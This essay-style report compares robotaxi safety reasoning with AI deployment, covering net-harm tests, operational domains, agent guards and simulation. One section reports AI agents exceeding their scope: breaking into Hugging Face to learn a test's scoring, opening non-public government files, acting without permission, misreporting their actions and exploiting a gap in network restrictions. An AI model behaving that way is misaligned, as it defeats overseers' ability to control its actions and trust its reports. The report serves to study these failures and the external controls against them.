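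The argument for this baseline is that if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model loses the developer customers and influence but does little to make the public safer. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Another argument concerns honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

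These arguments work only for harms where one model can substitute for another. An attacker looking for help with a weapon, for example, may need only one model that will provide it. But if a robotaxi company's cars hit pedestrians, it is no defence that a rival's cars do too, because each company's cars add to the injuries. The same is true of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to its own users.

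Even for misuse, a second model is rarely a perfect substitute for the first. Suppose that each developer's safeguards stop a determined attacker 90% of the time, and that they fail independently. With one model available, the attacker has a 10% chance of getting help. A second model raises this to 19%. If nine models are already available, a tenth adds only 4 percentage points, so its developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is small. Yet the ten models together have raised the attacker's chance from zero to 65%. If every developer uses the other nine models as its baseline, each has to answer for only 4 of those 65 points.

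Standards can also fall across the industry. If one developer relaxes its safeguards, a second can cite the first as a reason to relax its own, and a third can cite both. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits this decline, but still lets its safeguards fall to just above the level of the least careful competitor's. The developer that wants to release a model also decides whether a rival's system is comparable, and has an obvious interest in concluding that it is.

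Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of every relevant frontier developer, which would make it harder to gain an advantage by being careless. Until that happens, a developer that compares its model with a rival's could also publish a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021. Readers could then see how much the release adds and how far the industry has moved.

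## Does a net reduction in harm justify deploying an imperfect system?

A system that causes less harm than its baseline still hurts people. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but some of the people hurt in its cars' crashes would probably have been unharmed if the cars had not been on the road. Deciding whether the crashes avoided justify the ones that happened takes moral judgment as well as statistics.

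Engineers call the usual test positive risk balance. A system passes if

expected harm with deployment < expected harm without deployment.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's severity multiplied by its probability. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that people typically state the test for deployment as a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven vehicles, but that injuries and perhaps property damage should count too. When someone has to decide whether to deploy, the harm from the driverless cars and the harm from the human-driven vehicles are both forecasts.

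### A German rule and the car standards

The test gets its authority from a commission that the German transport minister appointed in 2016, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules. Under the second, licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". The third allows risks that technology cannot avoid, as long as the balance is fundamentally positive.

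These rules make a positive balance necessary for deployment, but not sufficient. The commission adds only that introducing such systems "may be" ethically required if they can reduce harm. A summary from iMOVE, a transport research centre, omits the "may" and calls automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. The commission rejects better safety alone as a justification for forcing people to use automated driving.

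The German car industry adopted positive risk balance, a net reduction in harm, as its guide (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). Most car safety standards and recalls use a different test, the absence of unreasonable risk. Industry standards concentrate on specific hazards that engineers have identified (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). A car can pass either test and fail the other. Tesla had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs, and a low overall crash rate would not have excused that behavior. By contrast, Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Crashes might rise sharply without any particular defect that would justify a recall.

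The two ideas overlap in international rules. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines UN Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. Under both, risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully, although neither defines "risk" or "safety". Showing the absence of unreasonable risk therefore requires a comparison with a careful driver, like the one in UK law.

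### From less harm to a duty to deploy

The full argument for deploying an imperfect system has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deploying the system would lower total expected harm.
2. Other things being equal, if people can reduce deaths and injuries while keeping most of the benefits of an activity, they should.
3. Other things are equal: deployment would wrong nobody, and no other option would do better.
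4. Therefore, someone should deploy the system.

*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) defends the principle in the second premise and draws a more radical conclusion from it. It argues that if driverless cars prove as safe as many people expect and cost about the same as ordinary ones, society may have to reconsider whether some human driving is permissible.

Few people would reject that principle, so most of the disagreement is about the other two premises. One difficulty is that deployment and no deployment are rarely the only options. Suppose a new car has 10% fewer deaths than the average car, entirely because of its automatic emergency braking, and its automated driving makes it slightly more dangerous than the same car with a human driver. The car has a positive risk balance, but selling it with the emergency braking and without the automated driving would save more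 lives. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early adopters of a supervised automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

### The cost of waiting for a better car

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many lives would be lost by keeping driverless cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates their results with two scenarios.

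| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | nearly perfect |
| Year when the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | by 2040 |
| Years from release until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release does better mainly because it gives the cars 20 more years to spread. They are least safe when few people own them, so their early faults add little to the total harm. The scenario also assumes that driving more miles helps the cars improve.

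Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Releasing driverless cars early saved more lives in most of them in the short term and in all of them in the long term. The advantage ranged from almost nothing to more than half a million lives. According to *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), these results depend on the user's assumptions about how fast the cars will spread and improve, which the model does not predict. The user also makes assumptions about growth in traffic, the safety of ordinary cars and how easily driverless cars can be upgraded. None of the listed inputs represents a shared defect that makes many cars crash at once.

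The early-release policy also assumes that the cars are 10% safer on the first day. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, cars would have to drive about 51 billion miles to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in deaths, so nobody could have confirmed the improvement before release. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. She also warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was a co-founder of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, and said this had no influence on the work.

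The early-release scenario did not happen. Consumers could not buy such a car in 2020, and Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, only about 0.006% of American driving. But Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is within the 75% to 90% range that Kalra and Groves used for nearly perfect cars, although their range was for deaths. If that record holds, the debate over delay is now mostly about how quickly robotaxis should expand.

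Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* describes two opposing views of that expansion, both of which compare it to a medical trial. A neurosurgeon argues that researchers end a trial early when a treatment is working so well that withholding it would be unethical. A writer of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths. The second comparison leaves out the control group. A trial of a cancer drug can continue even though patients die, as long as the death rate is no higher among those taking the drug than among those not taking it. A more serious problem with treating robotaxis like a drug trial is that patients agree to take part, whereas pedestrians never agreed to share the road with robotaxis.

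### Koopman's objections

Koopman accepts positive risk balance as a minimum, but his first objection to relying on it alone is that it ignores who gets hurt. He imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent passengers but triple pedestrian deaths from the 2022 US figure of 7,522. Total road deaths would fall from about 40,000 to about 22,600, but people who could not afford a robotaxi would face a much higher risk whenever they walked. The European Commission's ethics report, which Koopman and Widen cite, recommends that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if total harm falls.

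Koopman often makes this point by predicting that the public would not accept such a result. That is probably right, but the public can be mistaken. The stronger objection is that these pedestrians would be harmed for the sake of other people's safety.

Defenders of net benefit can reply that the current distribution of risk isn't fair either, and that a strict ban on raising anyone's risk would let a small increase for one group block a large gain for everyone else. Such a ban would also be hard to apply. If analysts checked 20 groups at the usual 5% level, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked worse off through luck alone. Koopman's own proposal allows for this by ruling out only a substantive increase in risk to an identifiable group.

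His second objection is that a good average doesn't excuse negligence in a particular case. If a driver runs a red light and kills someone, a court judges the driver by what happened at that junction. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to hold an automated system to the same standard of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible.

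This is a good reason to compensate victims and punish careless companies, but it doesn't settle whether the cars should stay on the road. Suspending one reckless driver's licence has little effect on anyone else, whereas suspending a robotaxi fleet for one reckless act would send all its passengers back to other transport, including human drivers who may crash more often. However, every car with the same software may repeat the act, so regulators have good reason to insist on a fix even when the fleet's average safety record is excellent.

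Koopman's third objection is that companies claim the benefits before they have shown them. In *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2024) warns that "long-term aspirational safety incurs real short-term risk". The argument from future benefits could even justify releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. Suppose that cars with a 10% higher death rate drive 1% of American miles for a year. At the 2024 death rate, they would kill about 40 more people than human drivers would. If the experience brought forward by one year a technology that saves 1,000 lives annually, releasing the cars would save more lives than it took. But the 40 would have died for the benefit of other people, and that benefit would have been only a forecast when the cars were released. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones, and call it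 ethically controversial.

Keeping a system off the road also relies on a forecast that it would save few enough people in the meantime to justify waiting. As a system's driving record grows, evidence can gradually replace both forecasts, as it largely has for Waymo on injuries but not yet on deaths. Koopman accepts that once a system meets every safety requirement, including those on negligence and the distribution of risk, nobody should hold it back in pursuit of perfection. He therefore disagrees with Kalra and Groves mainly about which requirements a system must meet besides being safer on average.

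### Eighty-two injuries prevented and five added

Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, 90 in vehicles and 10 on foot. A driverless fleet would prevent 82 of those injuries but cause 5 new ones, all to pedestrians. The total would fall from 100 to 23, but pedestrian injuries could rise or fall, depending on how many of the 82 prevented injuries would have been to pedestrians.

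| People injured per year | Human drivers | Fleet that prevents 80 occupant and 2 pedestrian injuries | Fleet that prevents 74 occupant and 8 pedestrian injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 90 | 10 | 16 |
| Pedestrians | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 23 |

With 7 pedestrian injuries, walking is safer than before, even though five people a year suffer injuries that human drivers would not have caused. The Ethics Commission considered a similar problem when it asked how cars should behave in unavoidable crashes. It concluded that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be harmed. The example fleet benefits vehicle occupants much more than pedestrians,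 so it would fail a strict reading of "equally", but each group still has good reason to welcome it.

With 13 pedestrian injuries, pedestrians as a group are worse off. The fleet would still reduce harm overall unless each pedestrian injury counted as much as about 27 injuries to occupants. Anyone who objects to this fleet must therefore think it is wrong to make pedestrians less safe for the benefit of people in cars, even when the benefit is much larger than the harm. The objection is weaker if the same people walk and ride, because each of them is then safer overall.

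The city could also look for a compromise, such as having the company keep its cars away from the busiest crossings or slow them down near pedestrians. Delaying the whole fleet for a year would spare three pedestrians from injury but leave 80 more vehicle occupants injured. The compromise would have to prevent only three pedestrian injuries in that year to leave pedestrians no worse off than before.

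### Health advice where there is no doctor

The net-benefit argument for deploying AI works best when the people who gain from the system also bear its risks. Suppose that 1,000 people with worrying symptoms have no doctor within reach, and that 100 of them would make a dangerous decision if they guessed what to do. Asking a model prevents 70 of those decisions but causes 10 new ones, so the total falls to 40. Since nobody can tell in advance who those 10 will be, each person has good reason to want access.

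Koopman's objections are weaker here. The risk stays with users, except in cases such as a parent asking about a sick child. The benefit is also large enough to measure before a wide release. A trial with about 280 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dangerous decisions from 10% to 4%, if researchers could judge the decisions reliably.

The developer would still have to check whether any group does worse with the model than without it. If the model gave poor answers in one language, for example, people who speak that language might be better off guessing. The developer would also still be responsible for an inexcusable answer, such as telling someone with crushing chest pain to go to bed. But for a million people in this position, withholding the model until it was perfect would mean 60,000 more dangerous decisions.

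### When one unknown probability decides the answer

The calculation is much less reliable when many people benefit a little and the feared harm is rare, enormous and likely to fall on people who never used the system. Suppose that releasing a model would save *B* lives a year but raise the annual probability of a disaster that kills *L* people by *q*. Release has a positive risk balance if

*B* > *q* × *L*,

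so the break-even probability is *B*/*L*. If better medical advice saves 10,000 lives a year, and the disaster is an engineered epidemic that kills 10 million people, the break-even probability is 0.1% a year.

| Added probability of disaster per year | Expected deaths from disaster | Net lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 100,000 | −90,000 |

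Measuring the benefits more accurately would help very little. If the model saved 20,000 lives instead of 10,000, the break-even probability would rise only to 0.2%, while plausible values of *q* might differ by a factor of 100. Waiting for a track record would be impractical too. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 years without a disaster to show that the annual probability was below 0.1%.

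The case for release is that people also die while the model is withheld, about 27 a day in this example. Nobody can name them, because nobody knows whose illness the model would have caught, but their deaths are no less important than deaths in an epidemic. The model might also make disasters less likely, perhaps by helping scientists develop vaccines, in which case *q* could be negative. If an imaginable disaster of unknown probability were enough to stop a technology, it would be hard to introduce anything powerful.

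The case against deployment is that a net-benefit test cannot justify a risk that nobody can estimate. Leaving *q* out of the calculation amounts to setting it at zero, which favors the developer without any evidence. The Ethics Commission's rule requires the system to promise less harm, so the burden falls on those who want to deploy it. The commission also said that people who create risks on the road must not sacrifice those who aren't involved, a group that would reasonably include people who have never used a chatbot. Regulators also couldn't reverse an epidemic the way they can recall a faulty car.

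The objection is right that an unknown probability can't be left out, but the test doesn't need an exact estimate. In this example, a credible argument that *q* is at most 0.02% would be enough to show a net benefit. If the best available evidence is consistent with anything from 0.01% to 1%, the test is inconclusive, and a developer that claims a net benefit is guessing.

Whether a delay is worthwhile then depends on how developers use it. A six-month delay would forgo saving 5,000 lives. If it allowed developers to build safeguards that cut the annual probability of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would prevent an expected 10,000 deaths in every year after release. If they learned nothing and changed nothing, they would face the same decision six months later. Kalra and Groves expected driverless cars to improve through use. Releasing the model to learn from its use would expose its common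 mistakes, but probably not how a rare disaster could happen.

A developer may also be able to keep most of a model's benefit while removing most of its danger. Suppose that blocking detailed help with virology reduced the number of lives saved each year from 10,000 to 9,500 and cut the added probability of disaster by 90%. The restricted model would have a positive balance for any original value of *q* below 0.95%, rather than 0.1%, and the new limit covers nearly all of the disputed range. The case for release would be much better, provided that the block still removed 90% of the risk when determined people tried to get around it.

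## Can a general-purpose AI be kept to the conditions it was tested in?

A model that refuses to give detailed help with virology works under narrower conditions than one that answers everything. Developers of driverless cars set such limits far more systematically, through the operational design domain. SAE International, the engineering society that publishes the standard vocabulary of driving automation, defines this as the operating conditions that a system is specifically designed to handle. They can include the area, road type, speed, weather, time of day and surrounding traffic. A robotaxi company might choose mapped city streets with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, in rain but not in snow.

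A safety claim covers only the domain defined for the system. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that a car may be safe on a highway in clear weather but not on city roads or in a storm. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the US Department of Defense's principles for AI, likewise limits its main claim to a system "operating within its defined scope".

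The car also has to detect when it is about to leave the domain. Some limits are easy to check. A route planner can rule out roads beyond the mapped area before the trip starts, and the car can measure its speed, read the time and detect heavy rain. For other limits, the car has to interpret a scene, such as a row of cones that closes a lane, early enough to stop. A car that brakes steadily from 65 miles per hour to a stop in ten seconds covers nearly 480 feet.

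When a trip can't safely continue, the system brings the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. A parking space or hard shoulder is usually best, because a car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new hazard. Large numbers of stopped cars can also disrupt traffic. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that disabled Waymos were probably partly to blame for heavy congestion in San Francisco on July 4.

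### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. The following April, its cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to an account of the recall filing in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea (*Waymo cheamă în service 4.000 de robotaxi-uri din cauza problemelor pe autostradă*). The cars had failed to recognise signs saying the ramps were closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while it worked on a fix, but on May 18 seven of its cars drove into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The next day, Waymo stopped all freeway driving and kept its cars on ordinary streets.

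The April restriction was too narrow because it covered only one city, and cars in other cities had the same weakness. The May restriction covered every freeway. A route planner can enforce that restriction without having to recognise traffic cones.

Waymo said at the time that its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). At that rate, they would have made about 490,000 passes in the seven weeks from early April, and the 13 known failures would amount to one in 38,000. But all 13 failures were on freeways, and the total apparently includes roadworks on ordinary streets. The failures should be compared with the number of freeway closures the cars met, which must be far smaller.

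In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the problem (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Freeway service began to return on July 30, after software updates to scene recognition and routing. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that, despite the updates, three cars drove into a construction zone on November 5, and that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars controlling traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued testing there with trained specialists at the wheel.

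Narrowing the domain in May was a sound response to weak evidence, but widening it again so soon was a mistake. The earlier failures had come in clusters, six in one city and seven in a single day in another area, so even several weeks without a failure would have been poor evidence that the update worked.

Waymo's responses to flooding show a similar difference between limits. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that, after a car drove into a flooded road in April, Waymo barred its cars from more of the conditions in which they might meet floodwater on faster roads. A month later, another car stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and Waymo paused its service there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). The first limit depended on judging where a flood was likely, which a complete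 pause did not require.

### Limits for a refund agent

Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that nobody can properly evaluate a general-purpose model without an operational domain, because it has too many applications and risks. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Under her approach, developers would assess each intended use separately, describing its application, the people involved, the ways others can interact with the system, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake.

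These categories help people find hazards, but an agent also needs limits that software can check while it runs. Suppose that an online retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. Its specification might look like this:

| | Limit | How the retailer detects or prevents a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers who have signed in | The login system checks their identity |
| Subjects | Refunds for goods bought in the last 60 days | The order system checks the date, and a classifier reads the conversation |
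| Tools | Looking up an order, issuing a refund, replying to the customer | The agent has no connection to any other tool |
| Data | That customer's own orders | The database rejects requests for anyone else's |
| Permissions | Up to $50 per order without approval, and $20,000 a day for all copies of the agent | The payment server refuses anything more |
| Length | 15 tool calls or 10 minutes | A separate program counts calls and keeps time |
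| Human review | Approval above $50, and a check of 2% of smaller refunds | The payment server waits for approval from a staff account |

The $50 limit has to apply to the total the retailer refunds on an order, or the agent could refund a $300 purchase in six payments. The daily limit matters if many copies of the agent make the same mistake. With 10,000 conversations a day about one order each, the limit per order alone would allow losses of up to $500,000 a day, but the daily limit caps them at $20,000.

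Most of these tests have a definite answer, but software can only estimate the subject of a conversation. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a way to handle such uncertainty in agents. Software estimates the probability that the situation is outside the domain, and a fixed rule then turns the estimate into a yes or no. For example, the retailer could stop the agent whenever that probability exceeds 5%.

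The rule makes the system's response predictable, but the estimate may still be wrong. If 200 of the 10,000 daily conversations went outside the permitted subjects, and the classifier caught 95% of them while wrongly stopping 1% of the others, it would miss 10 conversations a day and interrupt 98 permitted ones. None of the 10 could lead to an unapproved refund above $50, but the agent could still say something dangerous, for example if a customer returning a swollen battery asked whether it was safe to keep charging it until the courier arrived.

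Stopping the refund agent safely means cutting off its tools, saving the conversation and passing it to an employee. A separate program should do this, since a malfunctioning agent may not stop itself. As with a car, where it stops matters. If the agent has sent a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, the employee may pay the customer again. The payment server should therefore do both in one step. If no employee is working, the customer has to wait.

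The limit on length is the least familiar. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues for regulating advanced agents by how many actions they take without a human. Its main concern is catastrophic risk, but the reasoning applies to smaller harms too. If each action has an independent one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, a run of 10 actions has a 0.01% chance of causing harm and a run of 10,000 has a 9.5% chance. Long runs also give an agent more opportunity to combine individually harmless actions into a harmful plan.

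In its simplest form, Osogami's rule allows runs of up to *T* actions only once runs of up to *T* − 1 are known to have very low risk. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one run in 1,000 causes harm takes about 3,000 runs without harm at each length, so reaching 1,000 actions one at a time would take about three million runs. Doubling the length each time would take about 30,000 runs to get from 1 action to 1,024, but each test would then provide less evidence about whether the next length is safe. Counting actions also gives looking up an order the same weight as sending $50, so the retailer still needs the limits on money.

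### Guards with very small domains

All of these limits work by surrounding the model with checks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this the "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI". They argue that engineers can trust conventional software in critical systems because they know exactly how it works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so they recommend treating it as an untrusted component and having something else check its output. Training can make harmful output less common, but they expect it to leave a huge number of individually rare defects.

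Conventional software can check whether a refund exceeds $50, but it can't easily check whether a lane is closed or an answer about a battery is dangerous, so the guard may need machine learning too. The guard will then make its own mistakes, which matter most when they coincide with the model's. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations and the guard misses 1% of dangerous answers, a dangerous answer gets through once in 100,000 conversations. But if the same odd phrasing confuses both, and the guard misses half of the model's dangerous answers, one gets through every 2,000 conversations. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend guards that differ from the system they check.

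*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) also proposes giving individual guards very small operational domains, or "micro-ODDs". For a robotaxi, one guard might work only in daylight and decide only whether a freeway ramp is open. Engineers could test it on thousands of ramps, which is much easier than testing a system that has to understand every road. The retailer could similarly build a guard that looks for signs of fire risk in English messages about electrical goods. If a message arrived in Welsh, the guard would have to report that it could not judge the message, and the agent would hand the conversation to an employee.

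Small domains make each guard easier to test but create more boundaries to monitor. Something has to choose the right guard for each situation and detect when none applies. False alarms also accumulate. If every conversation passes through 20 guards, and each guard independently has a 0.5% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless one, nearly 10% of harmless conversations will be handed over unnecessarily.

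### Rules that software can enforce

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studied how many limits conventional software could enforce for agents with defined jobs. The researchers first reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard tests) of agent safety and security. They found that 61% gave no safety or security requirements, and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The few with rules precise enough to verify were all for agents in a specific domain.

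The researchers then examined the rules in three benchmarks and found that software could enforce 74% of them. Of the enforceable rules, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly of the requests an agent sends to its tools. For example, one rule forbids an airline agent to cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken. A developer can put this rule in the agent's instructions, which the agent may not follow, or have the booking system reject the cancellation.

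When the enforceable rules appeared only in the instructions, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Software checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. This may be because a rejected request gives the agent a chance to try something permitted. Using a more capable model also helped, but less than the checks did. On one benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%.

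The 74% is a share of rules, not of possible harm, and the remaining rules may include the most important ones. The agents also worked in domains where someone had already written down what they could and couldn't do.

### Language, breadth and customers

The domain of a general-purpose model is much harder to write down. Software can check a car's speed against a limit, but it can't measure where one subject ends and another begins. A customer who asks for a refund on baby formula, says it made the baby sick and then asks what to do has moved from shopping to medicine. If the agent stops at any mention of illness, it will fail customers who only want a refund. Driving has a milder form of this problem, as the closed freeway lanes showed, but a developer can always fall back on a clear limit, such as keeping its cars off freeways. A chatbot's developer has no equivalent way to keep it away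 from medicine.

Restricting a general-purpose AI is commercially difficult because people buy it because it is general. Robotaxi companies also face some pressure to operate in more places, since freeways and airports are important for Waymo's expansion. But a robotaxi confined to one city is still useful, while a general assistant confined to refunds has lost most of its value. A broader system also gives testers much more to cover. The refund agent's three tools form three pairs, while an assistant with 20 tools has 190 pairs and 1,140 combinations of three, before counting differences in users, subjects or data.

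Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that regulators focus on the deployed system and its context instead of the model alone. This works well for the retailer, which knows what its agent is for, but it helps less with a generic agent that can do almost any work done at a computer. They acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify or check for such an agent, and that its capabilities may cause harm even when nothing malfunctions. A developer could start with a narrow domain and widen it under permits, but each wider domain would still need limits that someone can check.

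### Agents that went beyond their assigned scope

A car that misses a closure sign is still driving, though in the wrong place, whereas an agent that can use the internet and write programs can begin an activity that nobody had considered. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the attack, said its main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. If so, the agents were still pursuing the test's goal when they went outside its intended scope.

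Such behaviour also led OpenAI to scrap the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reported two reasons. The model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken.

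These faults undermine two common safeguards. A limit that relies on an agent to ask for permission fails if the agent doesn't ask, and a reviewer who relies on the agent's account of its work may never find out. The retailer should therefore take its records from the payment server, not the agent's summary. These findings came from internal tests of a model that OpenAI chose not to release, so they don't show how often released agents exceed their scope.

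Limits outside the model can also fail. The same account describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models afterwards.

### What a developer can enforce from outside

A developer or deployer can enforce limits on an agent's users, tools, data, spending, running time and number of actions without relying on the model's judgment. Each limit needs a check that runs on a system the agent cannot alter, and the check should reject anything it does not explicitly permit. Testers should also try to get around the checks, because a forgotten connection or a password that grants too much access can let the agent bypass the limits.

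Human approval is enforced partly outside the agent. The payment server can block a $200 payment until an employee approves it, whatever the agent does. But whether the employee decides well depends on the time and information they have. Someone who has to approve 200 requests an hour has 18 seconds for each, and may read only a misleading summary from the agent.

Other limits depend on the model's behaviour, or on a second model that can also be wrong. These include staying on a subject, telling the truth, recognising an unusual situation and choosing well among permitted actions. An agent allowed to refund up to $50 can still refuse a customer who deserves $30. No external check can cover every sentence or decision an agent's job requires, so Bloomfield and Rushby go too far when they say that developers should stop trying to align models.

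The more an AI system is permitted to do, the more safety depends on how it behaves. Limiting its tools does little if one of them can run any program and reach any website. But a developer rarely has to grant such access for a whole job. A coding agent may need the internet for five minutes to download software libraries, and the developer can disconnect it for the remaining eight hours.

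## When can simulated use stand in for real use?

Simulation lets developers test a system in situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real life. Simulation credit is how much these tests may count in place of real use in a safety claim. The value of a simulated mile depends on what happens in it and what the developer wants to show, so regulators can't set a fixed exchange rate, such as 100 simulated miles for each real one. A million miles of empty, sunny road give almost no evidence of how a car handles cyclists at dusk. Running one difficult junction 1,000 times with small changes may expose faults, but it isn't the same as driving through 1,000 different junctions.

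Running more simulated miles also doesn't reduce a simulator's errors. Suppose a simulator predicts 10 crashes for the roads a fleet has already driven, but the fleet had 20. The developer could correct for this by doubling every simulated crash rate, but the count of 20 is partly luck, so the 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.2 to 3.1. If the next version of the software crashes once per million simulated miles, its real rate could be from 1.2 to 3.1 crashes per million miles, and another billion simulated miles would not narrow that range. The correction may also be wrong for the new version, for example if the update fixes only the faults that appear in the simulator.

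### Replayed, invented and oversampled scenes

The simplest simulated scenes are replays of recorded drives, with new software controlling the car in place of the person or software that originally drove it. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues, 2024) describes replays at the robotaxi company Zoox, where 800,000 recorded scenes covering about 50,000 miles produced 1,300 collisions, or one every 38 miles. Some simulated collisions are false alarms. If the new software brakes earlier than the original driver did, a recorded car behind may keep to its old path and hit the simulated car. The researchers consider many of the collisions a real concern, but they use the rate to tell whether a software change made the car better or worse, rather than to predict crashes on the road.

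Replays are also limited to situations that a car has already recorded, and few of those are crashes. Developers therefore generate new scenes, for example by adding a driver who runs a red light. Invented crashes can be unrealistic, with people behaving or vehicles moving in ways they rarely do. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to avoid this by using real crashes that resemble the current scene to guide the simulated road users. Even realistic scenes don't give a crash rate by themselves because, as *TeraSim* (2025) points out, predefined scenes don't occur in the same proportions as situations in real traffic. If a car fails 3 of 100 scenes that an engineer chose for their difficulty, the engineer can't convert that 3% into crashes per mile from those results alone.

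Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues applied to language models, makes this conversion possible. Here the developer oversamples dangerous scenes. After *n* simulated scenes, the estimated crash rate per scene is

(1/*n*) × Σ *c*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*),

where *c*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if scene *xᵢ* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, *P* is the scene's probability in real traffic, and *Q* is its probability in the simulator.

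Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van in one real scene in 10,000, and the developer includes this in half of its simulated scenes. Each simulated scene with the child has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the car hits the child in 10 of 1,000 simulated scenes, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or two crashes per million real scenes. Without oversampling, the developer would need about five million simulated scenes to see ten such crashes.

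The estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the value of *P*. If children actually run out in one scene in 2,000, the true rate is ten crashes per million scenes, and more simulation would not reveal the mistake. The developer can also miss a danger entirely by oversampling the wrong scenes. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a common remedy, drawing scenes from a mixture that covers all the main ways a crash can happen. Farid and colleagues sorted similar scenes into groups, and when they tested only the scenes that looked hardest, they missed 8% of the groups. Their preferred method samples from every group, tests the harder groups more often, and scales up each group's collisions to account for the scenes it left untested.

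### A faster search for highway accidents

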